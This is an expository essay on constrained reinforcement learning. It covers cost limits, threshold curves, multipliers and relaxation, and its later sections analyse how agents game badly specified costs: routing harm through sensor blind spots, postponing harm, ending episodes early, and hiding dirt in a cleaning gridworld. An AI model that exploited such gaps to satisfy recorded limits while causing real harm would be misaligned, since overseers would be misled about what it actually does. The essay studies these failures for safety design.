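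### Where benchmark limits come from

The limit of 25 comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Ray and colleagues used this limit in every constrained run but gave no reason for it. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, and the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction, so the limit allows 2.5 percent of steps to be unsafe. One limit covers all kinds of unsafe interaction, so the agent can offset a collision with a moving object by avoiding contact with a vase. The environments set no threshold, because Ray and colleagues think the human designer should choose it.

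They do describe a good threshold. A safety requirement generally has a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and the threshold should sit there. 25 is unlikely to be that point, since a robot that drives into a danger zone on 10 steps is surely safer than one that does so on 25.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, kept the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also used this limit in the experiments described earlier. From the published results, we can calculate how strict the same limit is in different tasks.

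| Task | Cost of an unconstrained agent | Reduction needed to reach 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot pushing a box | 33 | 24% |
| Simple robot moving to goals | 48 | 48% |
| Car pressing buttons | 402 | 94% |
| Four-legged robot running in a circle | 829 | 97% |

The size of the reduction does not predict how much reward is lost. In the circle task, one algorithm met the limit and earned 77 percent of the unconstrained reward. In the button task, where the reduction is slightly smaller, only two of eight constrained algorithms met the limit, and the better of them earned 1 percent. A better policy may exist, but at this limit the task is little help in judging which algorithm is best.

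Later papers do give reasons for their limits, though mostly about testing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) sets each task's limit according to its difficulty, so that the comparison between algorithms stays informative. When the paper applies a uniform limit of 20 as a check, every method's returns fall to near zero on two tasks, Push and Button. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, lets researchers adjust the limit to change a task's difficulty. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, list a budget of 5 for a grid world among their settings without comment.

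*SB-TRPO* (2025) is an exception because its limit is at least based on harm. It sets the limit to 0, aiming for safety on almost every run. But if costs cannot be negative, no policy can have a cost below 0, so strict feasibility fails and learning may fail too. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), agents trained with a limit of 0 on several simulated robots had very few failures but learned nothing about the task, so the experiments use a limit of 0.1. If each failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, this limit allows failures in one out of ten episodes.

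Such choices are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they give no reason to use the same numbers in a real system. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) shows that small changes to the cost limit can affect safety. The paper varies the limit between 2.8 and 3.3 in a simulated treatment problem and measures how often patients' lactate stays in a safe range. One version of CPO was almost perfectly safe at some limits and less safe at others. The paper concludes that designers should choose the limit together with the algorithm and the timing of its interventions.

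This makes sense as tuning advice, but what a patient can tolerate doesn't depend on the algorithm. It would be clearer to keep two numbers, a requirement and a training threshold. The designer fixes the requirement in advance, then tunes the threshold until the finished policy meets the requirement.

### The reward-threshold curve

Let V(d) be the highest reward that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most d. The reward-threshold curve plots V(d) against d. For the delivery robot with only a harm limit, the curve starts at d = 1, because no policy has an expected harm below 1. It then rises as V(d) = 2 + 2d until d = 4, where the robot always takes route A, and stays at 10 after that.

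Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a curve never falls as the limit loosens and that it is concave, so each further unit of loosening gains no more reward than the one before. Concavity follows from mixing policies. If a fair coin toss at the start of each episode chooses between the best policies for two thresholds, d and d′, the expected cost is at most halfway between d and d′, and the expected reward is exactly halfway between V(d) and V(d′). The best policy for the halfway threshold must earn at least that much reward, so the curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

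The argument requires the delivery robot's software to be able to randomise. If it cannot, the robot's reward stays at 4 as the harm limit rises from 1, then jumps to 10 when the limit reaches 4. Loosening the limit from 1 to any value below 4 therefore does not increase the reward.

The slope of the curve is the Lagrange multiplier. Let λ be an optimal multiplier at threshold d. By strong duality, no policy π has a Lagrangian above V(d), so

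J(π) ≤ V(d) + λ (J_C(π) − d),

where J_C(π) is the policy's expected cost. Now let π be the best policy for another threshold d′. Its cost is at most d′, which gives

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ (d′ − d).

A straight line of slope λ through the point at d therefore lies on or above the whole curve. Where the curve is smooth, the tangent is the only such line. For the delivery robot with a harm limit between 1 and 4, the slope is 2, which is the multiplier found earlier. The curve ends at d = 1, so any steeper line through that point also lies above it, which is why every multiplier from 2 upwards was optimal there.

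A multiplier thus estimates, without retraining, how much reward the agent would gain from a slightly looser limit. The estimate is reliable only for small changes. Suppose the robot gains a third route, C, with a reward of 9 and a harm of 2. The curve then rises from 4 to 9 as the harm limit goes from 1 to 2, a slope of 5, and from 9 to 10 as the limit goes from 2 to 4, a slope of 0.5. Tightening the limit from 2 to 1.5 gives up 2.5 units of reward to avoid only half a unit of harm. Loosening it from 2 to 4 doubles the harm for one extra unit of reward. A designer who had picked 1.5 or 4 because it was a round number would probably want to reconsider.

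But the bend at 2 does not make a harm of 2 acceptable. If people on the street should not have to bear more than 1.5, the designer has to give up the 2.5 units of reward.

For larger problems, designers have to estimate the curve by training at several thresholds, so the estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the task. *OmniPiano* (2026) does this for simulated robot hands that play the piano under a limit on actuator power. It tests limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, each with three seeds and 5 million training steps. With CPO, the two stricter limits led to lower reward and less accurate playing than the two looser ones. With another algorithm, CUP, playing was least accurate at the loosest limit. If the reward was also lowest there, training had failed to find the best policy, because loosening a limit cannot lower the best achievable reward. Both algorithms still exceeded the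 strictest limit at the end of training, either because that limit is infeasible or because they needed more training.

With several limits, the curve becomes a surface, and each multiplier is its slope with respect to one limit. When harm and delay both have limits, the delivery robot's best reward is 2 plus twice the harm limit, up to a maximum of 10, whenever the two limits sum to at least 5. Limits of 2 and 2 are infeasible. The designer can restore feasibility by raising the harm limit to 3, for a reward of 8, or the delay limit to 3, for a reward of 6. A designer who considered only reward would always loosen the harm limit, so the designer also needs to specify how undesirable it is to loosen each limit.

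### Putting a price on relaxation

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro let the agent choose the relaxation and charge it for doing so. They have in mind problems whose limits nobody knows in advance, such as dividing a budget among many users. They write their constraints as floors, but in terms of cost limits, the agent picks a policy π and a relaxation uᵢ for each limit, and the problem is to

maximise J(π) − h(u) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ + uᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

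The function h is the price of relaxation. It is zero when u is zero, and it is convex, so each further unit of relaxation costs at least as much as the last. (The formal definition calls h concave, which seems to be a slip, since the surrounding results treat it as convex.)

As a limit loosens, its marginal price rises and the marginal gain in reward falls. The agent should stop where the two are equal, which Ding, Huan and Ribeiro call a resilient equilibrium. Because the marginal gain is the multiplier, the condition for each limit is

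∂h/∂uᵢ = λᵢ.

They prove that an equilibrium always exists, and that it is unique if h is strictly convex.

For the delivery robot with both limits at 2, let the price be 2 times the sum of the squared relaxations. Taking route A with probability p requires relaxing harm by 3p − 1 and delay by 2 − 3p, which always add up to 1 when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. The robot maximises

4 + 6p − 2(3p − 1)² − 2(2 − 3p)².

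The best p is 7/12, where the harm threshold is relaxed by 0.75, the delay threshold is relaxed by 0.25, and the reward is 7.5. The marginal penalty for relaxing each threshold is four times its relaxation, or 3 for harm and 1 for delay. These marginal penalties are the constraints' multipliers.

These multipliers are finite, although the original problem had none. At the edge of feasibility, where the two limits sum to exactly 5, any pair of multipliers is optimal if the harm multiplier exceeds the delay multiplier by 2. The penalty for loosening the limits determines both the pair and the point on the edge, so different penalty coefficients give different compromises between the two limits.

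| Price coefficient | Harm relaxed by | Delay relaxed by | Reward | Multipliers (harm, delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 7.05 | 21, 19 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 3, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2, 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2, 0 |

When the penalty coefficient is very high, the robot's policy approaches the one that minimises squared violations regardless of reward. At a coefficient of 1, the robot relaxes only the harm limit. Below 1, it relaxes the harm limit further than it needs to, because the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

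When the penalty for loosening either limit has the same coefficient of 2, the harm limit loosens three times as far as the delay limit because loosening it gains more reward. A designer who wants to protect people from harm has to penalize loosening the harm limit more heavily. With coefficients of 10 for harm and 2 for delay, the split reverses, so the harm limit loosens by 0.25 and the delay limit by 0.75, and the reward falls to 6.5.

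The designer can also use the multipliers to check the result. If the multipliers are 3 for harm and 1 for delay, the robot treats one unit of harm as equivalent to three units of delay or three units of reward. A designer who finds that trade-off unacceptable should change the penalty and solve the problem again.

### The algorithm and the monitoring experiments

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro add one step to the primal-dual method. In each round, the policy improves on the reward minus the weighted costs, as before. The relaxation and the multiplier of each limit then change by

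uᵢ ← uᵢ + η (λᵢ − ∂h/∂uᵢ),

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ − uᵢ)).

If a limit is impossible to meet, its multiplier rises, which loosens the limit until the policy meets it. The multiplier then stops growing, whereas in the ordinary method it would keep growing.

The theory also requires only a weaker form of strict feasibility, in which some policy satisfies some relaxed version of the limits with a margin. A designer can nearly always meet this condition by loosening the limits enough. For the delivery robot, p = 1/2 with both limits relaxed by 1 leaves a margin of 0.5. The reward of 7 minus the relaxation penalty of 4 gives a net value of 3, while the best net value is 6.25, so neither multiplier can exceed (6.25 − 3)/0.5 = 6.5.

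Averaged over T rounds, the loss of net reward and the violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. This violation is measured against the relaxed limits, so the guarantee doesn't cover the original ones. The policies may still oscillate from round to round. A second version of the algorithm damps the oscillation by taking each step with gradients from a predicted next point. Its latest policy converges if the price is strongly convex and the best policies don't differ in how often they visit each state. In a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, only the first version oscillated at 0.03, the lowest of three price coefficients.

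In their main experiments, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro use the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, in which an agent earns reward for time at a base and must spend a minimum amount of time in each of two other regions. They deliberately set these floors so high that no policy can meet both. The first region requires a discounted total of 7, with each step there counting for 1, and the second requires 9, with each step counting for 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would have to spend 70 percent of its discounted time in the first region and 75 percent in the second. Both versions of the algorithm lowered both floors, one more than the other, and found a policy that still visits the base.

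They repeated the test on a 100-cell grid with three areas and the same floors. Without relaxation, the algorithm's policy never monitored the main area, which is the one that earns reward. With relaxation and a penalty coefficient of 0.08, the policy divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward.

The result is consistent with how multipliers behave when limits conflict: the penalties grow until they outweigh the reward. It is less clear that the non-resilient policy was wrong. Its designer had asked for the agent to spend 145 percent of its time in the other two areas, and ignoring the main area is a reasonable response to that request. The resilient policy looks better only if the designer did not mean the floors literally. The experiments are also small, with a known model and a fixed random seed, and they do not show how a designer should pick 0.08.

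### Is a price just a weight again?

A critic can object that this brings back the problem constraints were meant to solve. Designers turned to limits because they could not choose a weight on cost, and now they have to choose a penalty for loosening the limits. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, trained agents with four fixed weights between 0.1 and 2 and found the balance of reward and cost highly sensitive to the choice. In one task, a well-chosen weight produced an agent with almost no cost and the highest reward of all the methods within the limit, but finding such a weight takes slow, resource-intensive trial and error.

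The objection is mathematically correct. For a given policy, the relaxation with the lowest penalty is exactly as large as the constraint violation. A quadratic penalty on the relaxation is therefore equivalent to a penalty on squared violations, and a fixed penalty per unit of relaxation is equivalent to a cap on the multipliers.

But a rising penalty rate behaves better than a fixed weight. If the delivery robot's designer subtracts harm and delay from the reward with the same weight on each, the robot always takes route A, whatever the weight, because harm and delay always sum to 5. If only harm is weighted, the robot switches abruptly from one route to the other, as shown earlier. A rising penalty rate instead produces a mixture of routes that changes gradually, so doubling the coefficient from 2 to 4 lowers the reward only from 7.5 to 7.25. The penalty also applies only to the excess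 over a limit, so a cost that stays well within its limit doesn't affect the policy.

This reply is convincing when the limits conflict, because some trade-off between violations is then unavoidable. Without a stated penalty, the cap on the multipliers or the order of the constraints in the code determines that trade-off. The reply fails when the limits are feasible. With only the harm limit of 2 and a penalty of twice the squared relaxation, the robot relaxes the limit by 0.5, although it could have met it. A purely quadratic penalty is almost zero for the first small violation, so the robot always gives up part of any limit that reduces its reward.

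The designer can fix this by penalizing relaxation at a substantial rate from the start. If the designer adds 3 per unit of relaxation to the penalty, which is more than the multiplier of 2, the robot meets the harm limit exactly when that is the only limit. When both limits apply, the relaxations are still 0.75 and 0.25, because they must sum to 1 with or without the added penalty. A designer who cannot estimate the multiplier in advance could instead test for infeasibility first and allow relaxation only if the limits conflict.

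### Budgets that change during training

Some methods loosen a limit only temporarily, to help the agent learn. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a threshold of ηd, where η is greater than 1, and lowers it in equal steps to the intended threshold d. With d = 25, η = 2 and a schedule of 100 epochs, the limit is 50 at the start, 37.5 halfway through and 25 from epoch 100 onwards. The paper's first reason for this is that early estimates of future cost are unreliable and may penalise the agent too heavily. Its second is that an agent that settles into safe behaviour too soon may never explore enough to learn the task.

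Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that such schedules depend on expert knowledge of the task. Their algorithm adjusts the cost budget automatically by alternating between two problems. It first maximises reward under the current budget, then minimises cost while keeping at least that much reward. The lower cost becomes the next budget. When neither step changes anything further, the algorithm moves the budget part of the way towards the intended one, projects the policy onto the new limit if that limit is stricter, and starts again.

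The alternation helps an agent that is stuck with an inefficient policy. With the original two routes and only a harm limit, the delivery robot never has such a policy, because no mixture of the routes beats another on both harm and reward. Only the adjustments to the budget therefore have any effect. If the budget starts at 3 and each adjustment halves its distance from a limit of 2, it goes to 2.5, 2.25 and so on.

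Ma and colleagues report that their method achieved higher rewards than common methods under the same final budget, in tests on Safety Gymnasium and with simulated four-legged robots. The method allows constraint violations during training, so it is better suited to training in simulators than in the real world.

Neither approach can make an infeasible limit feasible. If the intended harm limit is 0.5, the same adjustments take the delivery robot's budget from 3 to 1.75, then to 1.125 and then to about 0.81, which no policy can meet. The procedure as written returns a policy only when the budget reaches its target, so it returns none here.

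### Choosing the limit at deployment

A designer can also train an agent for many thresholds at once and set the actual limit only at deployment. Girstl and colleagues point to the budgeted Markov decision process as a way to change the budget without retraining, though the cost function has to stay the same. If the delivery robot has only a harm limit d, between 1 and 4, such a policy would take route A with probability (d − 1)/3. The designer could then see the reward at every threshold in that range before choosing one.

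*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests this idea with agents that learn from recorded data. Its method, CAPS, switches between several learned policies to suit the cost limit. With three sets of cost limits, CAPS stayed safe in 18, 31 and 33 cases, against 11, 19 and 22 for an earlier method called CDT. But the paper averages normalised costs over three thresholds before judging whether an agent is safe, so an agent that exceeds the strictest limit can still count as safe if it stays far enough below the others.

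CDT needs a target for the reward as well as the cost, so its user can also choose a pair of targets that no policy can meet. For the delivery robot, a reward of 8 with a harm of 2 lies above the curve, since the best reward at that harm is 6.

There seems to be little published evidence on what these policies do when the requested threshold is unattainable. A neural network produces an action for any input, so it won't flag an impossible request unless the designer adds a check. Sometimes the result is harmless, as when a delivery robot given a harm threshold of 0.5 might take route B every time, which is the best it can do.

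With two limits, the outcome is less predictable. Suppose the robot learns the best policy for every feasible pair of limits. The harm limit alone then determines how often it should take route A, because the robot maximizes reward by taking that route as often as the harm limit allows, and doing so always meets the delay limit too. The network can therefore learn to ignore the delay limit without making any training errors. Given an infeasible pair, such as limits of 2 on both harm and delay, it would take route A on a third of trips, which meets the harm limit but raises delay to 3. To prevent this, the designer can compute which pairs are feasible and have the robot reject any others.

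## How agents exploit gaps in a cost definition

Designers have to write the cost function as well as the reward, and *ROSARL* (2023) points out that this can be as hard as writing a reward. Yet researchers often recommend constraints as protection against badly specified rewards. Tessler and colleagues, for instance, observe that agents exploit loopholes in the reward and suggest that constraints may solve the problem. Researchers working on either the reward or the cost tend to assume that the other is well specified. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit an error in its reward, but it assumes that the constraints are well specified.

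*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines safety hacking as a failure in which an output passes a learned safety check but violates the true constraint. The paper studies systems that generate several candidate outputs and keep the best one that passes the check. In these systems, the risk depends on how often the generator produces unsafe outputs that pass and how high their learned reward is. In reinforcement learning, training also changes which behaviours the agent produces, so an agent can come to rely on an error it first encountered by accident.

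### Why a growing multiplier favours errors

With a fixed multiplier λ, a learner maximises the reward r minus λ times the recorded cost ĉ. If c is the true cost, this quantity is

r − λĉ = (r − λc) + λ(c − ĉ).

The first term is what the designer wanted the agent to maximise. The second is a bonus of λ for every unit of harm that the cost function misses, so the bonus grows as the multiplier λ rises. The agent can earn this bonus without knowing about the error, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

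Suppose the delivery robot finds a new route C across a courtyard where the harm sensor does not work. This route replaces the route C used in the discussion of thresholds.

| | Reward | Recorded harm | True harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Route B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Route C | 9 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Threshold | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A earns 1 more unit of reward than C, so the robot chooses A over C when the multiplier on harm is zero. C has 4 fewer units of recorded harm, so the robot switches to C once the multiplier exceeds 1/4. The same calculation applies to any behaviour whose recorded cost is too low. The agent switches to that behaviour once the multiplier exceeds the loss in reward divided by the reduction in recorded cost.

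### An infeasible problem that appears to be solved

Route C has no recorded harm and a delay of only 1, so the two limits no longer seem to conflict. The best policy under the recorded limits takes routes A and C half the time each.

| Situation | Reward | Recorded harm | True harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints: always A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Both limits, routes A and B: half each | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
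| Both limits, all routes: A and C half each | 9.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The constrained robot does more true harm than a robot with no constraints. It also does twice as much harm as it did under the equal compromise between A and B, although that compromise visibly violated both limits.

Route C also removes the usual warning signs of infeasibility. With a step size of 0.1 and multipliers that start at zero, the robot takes A for two rounds and then alternates between C and A. The harm multiplier moves between 0.2 and 0.4 and the delay multiplier stays at zero, whereas without route C the sum of the two multipliers grew without bound. The certificate of infeasibility no longer applies, because the recorded harm and delay of C add up to only 1. A designer who watched the multipliers settle would probably conclude that longer training had solved the problem.

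The multipliers would behave differently if they responded to the true cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of 0. The safe action earns no reward, while the unsafe one earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. The agent chooses its actions using a learned cost model that predicts zero cost for both, but its multiplier responds to real costs. The agent keeps taking the unsafe action, so the multiplier grows without bound, but this doesn't change the agent's behavior because the multiplier is applied to a predicted cost of zero. The designer can at least see the multiplier growing. On route C, the policy and the multiplier both use the faulty sensor, so the designer sees no sign of the problem.

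Infeasibility makes blind spots more dangerous. Suppose route C earned no reward. With only the harm limit, the robot would ignore C and take A on a third of its trips, with a true harm of 2. With both limits, it has to use C, because A and B each record 5 units of harm and delay combined and the limits allow only 4. C records 1, so any policy that meets both recorded limits takes C on at least a quarter of its trips. The best such policy has a true harm of 3.5 and earns 5.5, which is less than the robot earned with the harm limit alone.

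If the true limits are infeasible, a policy can appear to meet them only if the recorded costs are wrong. So when a long-standing conflict between limits suddenly disappears during training, the designer should check what the agent has started doing.

### Wrong weight, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides errors in reward functions into three classes. The cost versions in the table below are adapted from these classes. The last column gives the number of the paper's proxy rewards for which training larger neural networks led to a lower true reward.

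| Error | Their example for a reward | Adapted to a cost | Proxies that lowered true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Carbon emissions count too little against commuting time | Hitting a person costs the same as hitting a vase | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | High average speed stands in for short commutes | The number of complaints stands in for harm to pedestrians | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | A city monitors speed only on highways | Harm sensors cover only the main streets | 1 of 1 |

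Each error gives a constrained agent a different way to meet its limit. If hitting a person has the same cost as hitting a vase, the agent can hit a person and offset the cost by avoiding a vase. If complaints stand in for harm, it can drive through streets where people rarely complain. If sensors cover only the main streets, it can move the harm to the side streets, which is essentially what happens on route C.

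The experiments covered nine proxies in four simulated settings: highway traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and an Atari game. Optimizing five of the proxies lowered the true reward, abruptly in four cases. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars merging onto a highway and earned reward for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. This let the more numerous highway cars drive faster but left the people on the ramp stuck. An agent could exploit a limit on slow highway traffic in the same way.

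Nine proxies are too few to rank the classes by danger. The one misweighted proxy in the Atari game counts as harmless in the comparison of network sizes. But when Pan and colleagues varied the length of training instead, true reward first rose and then fell as the agent trained on a misweighted proxy in that game. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration also lowered true reward. So a cost function that works in tests with a small or briefly trained agent may still fail with a more capable one.

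A proxy that matches the truth on ordinary data can still be exploited. In most of the environments, the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated even for policies that exploited the difference. In the delivery robot example, recorded harm equals true harm on every trip as long as the robot takes only routes A and B. The error appears only on a route that the robot has no reason to prefer until the multiplier has risen. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they tested performed little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

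### Gaps created by the form of the constraint

Even a cost function that records every harm correctly can leave gaps, because the constraint also specifies how to add the harms up.

Training can miss the rare disasters that a limit on average harm permits. Suppose a route causes no harm on 999 trips out of 1,000 and a harm of 1,500 on the remaining one. Its average harm is 1.5, which is within the limit of 2. If a learner estimates harm from batches of 100 trips, about 90 percent of the batches will contain no disaster. The estimated harm in those batches is zero, so the multiplier falls.

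*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) looks for such problems by measuring the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes, which would be 15 for this route. It tests five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and uses this measure to identify policies that meet the budget on average but exceed it in their worst episodes. Limits on plain averages remain common partly because they are convenient. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) notes that such limits let an agent estimate future costs with the ordinary Bellman equation, the same recursive rule it uses for rewards.

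Averaging over training hides violations in a similar way. Some theoretical work adds up each episode's expected cost minus the budget, so episodes below the budget cancel those above it. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) points out that an algorithm can alternate between exceeding the budget and staying below it, yet have no cumulative violation. If only the harm limit applies, a delivery robot that always takes A in one episode and always takes B in the next two has violations of +2, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. Counting only the positive violations prevents this cancellation.

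Discounting favours delayed harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm of 10 counts as 10 if it happens immediately but as only 1.3 if it happens 200 steps later. An agent can therefore meet a cost limit of 2 by postponing the harm. It gains nothing if it has to postpone the reward as well, so the gap matters most when reward comes early and harm comes late, as when a robot saves time by skipping maintenance.

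In the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, discounting affects only part of the training. The policy of their torque-limited robots learns from a discounted penalty, which is easier to estimate, but the multiplier responds to the true average. If harm occurs 200 steps after the action that caused it, it counts in full towards the multiplier's update, but only 13 percent of the penalty reaches the policy. The multiplier has to grow about seven times as large to have the same effect, and it then over-penalises harm that occurs sooner. To prove that the algorithm finds a feasible policy, Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of the discounted penalty also meets the original limit. This is plausible for torque, since a robot that applies no torque minimises both the discounted penalty and the true average. They acknowledge that if the assumption fails, the discounted penalty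 may not guide the policy to a feasible solution.

Ending an episode early can also help an agent meet its cost limit, because costs stop accumulating. Suppose each step in contact with a wall costs 1, and a serious crash costs 1 and ends the episode. An agent that scrapes along the wall for 30 steps exceeds a limit of 25, but one that crashes at the tenth step may incur a cost as low as 1. The agent can't collect any reward after the crash, so crashing early benefits it only if it has already collected most of the reward it can get.

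The incentive is stronger if the reward is negative. In a grid world that Tessler and colleagues tested, a rover receives −0.01 per step and nothing for reaching its goal, and hitting a rock ends the episode with a penalty. With their discount factor of 0.99, 20 more steps add up to a reward of about −0.18. If the crash penalty were fixed below 0.18, the rover would do better to hit a nearby rock than to finish a journey of that length. Tessler and colleagues started the penalty at 0.6 and adjusted it to keep the probability of a crash below a limit. Crashing early cannot reduce that probability, so a constraint on crash probability does not have this gap.

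### Hackable proxies and capped costs

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy increases one and decreases the other. For example, if cleaning each of three rooms is equally valuable, a cleaning robot's designer can safely reward only the attic and the bedroom, because the robot never scores higher by cleaning fewer rooms. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both other rooms.

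The robot in that example either cleans a room or doesn't, but almost no safe proxies exist once an agent can randomise freely. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable over all stationary policies, then either they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered. But useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones.

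Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only problem is some obscure behaviour that training is unlikely to find and that scores badly on the proxy but well on the true reward. They mention constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative to maximising a reward.

A proxy for a capped cost is adequate if every policy that meets the recorded limit also meets the true one, which is an easier test than ranking policies correctly. Overcounting harm is therefore safe. If the harm sensor read 5 on route B and 4 on route A, it would rank them in the wrong order, but no policy over these two routes could do more true harm than the sensor recorded. Undercounting on even one route can let a policy exceed the true limit. In the three-route example, always taking C meets the recorded limit but has a true harm of 6.

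During training, however, the theorem applies almost unchanged. In each round, a multiplier method maximises r − λĉ, which is a proxy reward for r − λc. This pair of rewards is hackable unless the error in ĉ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged or one of the two rewards is constant. The cap only affects how far the multiplier λ rises.

### Goodhart's law and the strictness of a limit

How far the multiplier rises matters because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise it too hard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small simulated problems such as grid worlds and random decision processes. As policies were trained on proxy rewards with increasing optimisation pressure, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases. The experiment generated its proxies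 by blending random reward functions, so that percentage is weak evidence of how often real designers' proxies fail.

Their explanation also applies to costs. Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking each route a third of the time, then ignores reward and changes its choices in whatever way reduces recorded harm fastest. To make the effect visible, let the true harm of route C be 4 instead of 6.

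| Stage | A | B | C | Recorded harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Recorded harm reaches 1 | 15% | 38% | 46% | 1.00 | 2.85 |
| Robot stops using A | 0% | 43% | 57% | 0.43 | 2.71 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 4.00 |

At first, true harm falls along with recorded harm because the robot uses route A less. Once it no longer uses A, it can reduce recorded harm only by replacing B with C, which raises true harm. At that point, the policy has reached the boundary of the set of possible occupancy measures and has to change direction.

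Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. The designer must supply an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, measured over changes in behaviour that the agent can make. Training should stop when the improvement in the proxy, divided by the distance the occupancy measure moves, falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy. In the example, the true angle is about 74 degrees, which gives a cutoff of 2.83. The proxy improves at a rate of 2.94 on the first part of the path and 0.71 on the last, so the rule stops training exactly where true harm is lowest. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't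 fall.

A cost limit can act as a crude stopping rule. In the table, a limit of 1 would stop the reduction in recorded harm while true harm is still falling. A limit of 0 would push the robot past the turning point and onto route C for every trip. When the true limits conflict, the multipliers keep growing, and so does the pressure to reduce the recorded cost, until the agent finds a behaviour that the cost function does not count. Tightening a limit on an imperfect cost can therefore increase the harm the designer wanted to prevent.

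### The cleaning gridworld

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, uses a constraint to correct a faulty reward. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four with dirt and one with a disposal bin. It can carry one unit of dirt at a time. A sensor rewards the robot for every cell that doesn't look dirty, but the true goal is to put the dirt in the bin. The robot can collect reward without doing this by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it.

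Osei's cost function charges 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end of the episode. This leads to an exact identity. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been covered, carried off without delivery, or delivered. Over an episode, therefore,

proxy reward = true reward + cost.

Osei trained one agent on the proxy alone and another with a fixed multiplier of 2 on the cost. In the final test run, each agent left 23 cells looking clean, but the first had covered two units of dirt and delivered none, while the second had delivered two of the four units and covered none.

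The identity explains why the penalty should work. Subtracting λ times the cost from the proxy reward leaves the true reward plus (1 − λ) times the cost. With λ = 1 this is the true reward, and with λ = 2 it is the true reward minus an extra penalty for cheating. The agent never receives the true reward directly, but a designer who can write this cost function could also have written the correct reward. Osei already knew both exploits when writing the cost, so the example shows that a complete list of exploits can repair a proxy, but does not test what happens when the list is incomplete.

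The two agents also differed in more than the penalty. The constrained agent trained for 800 episodes and the baseline for 500. Exploration reached its minimum after 300 episodes, which left the constrained agent 500 episodes to refine its policy and the baseline 200. The constrained agent also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. Osei describes the demonstrations only as part of the fix, so it is unclear whether the baseline had them. They evidently mattered, because in an earlier version new experience overwrote them and the constrained agent's true reward fell back towards the baseline's. Both agents trained on a single layout, and Osei makes no claim about others.

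The reported numbers raise further doubts. Osei describes the constrained agent as free of both exploits, but its cost was 1 even though it covered nothing, so by the definition of the cost it must have ended the episode with undelivered dirt. The baseline's figures are also inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells and ends with 23, a gain of 3, but the check of the identity lists a gain of 2.

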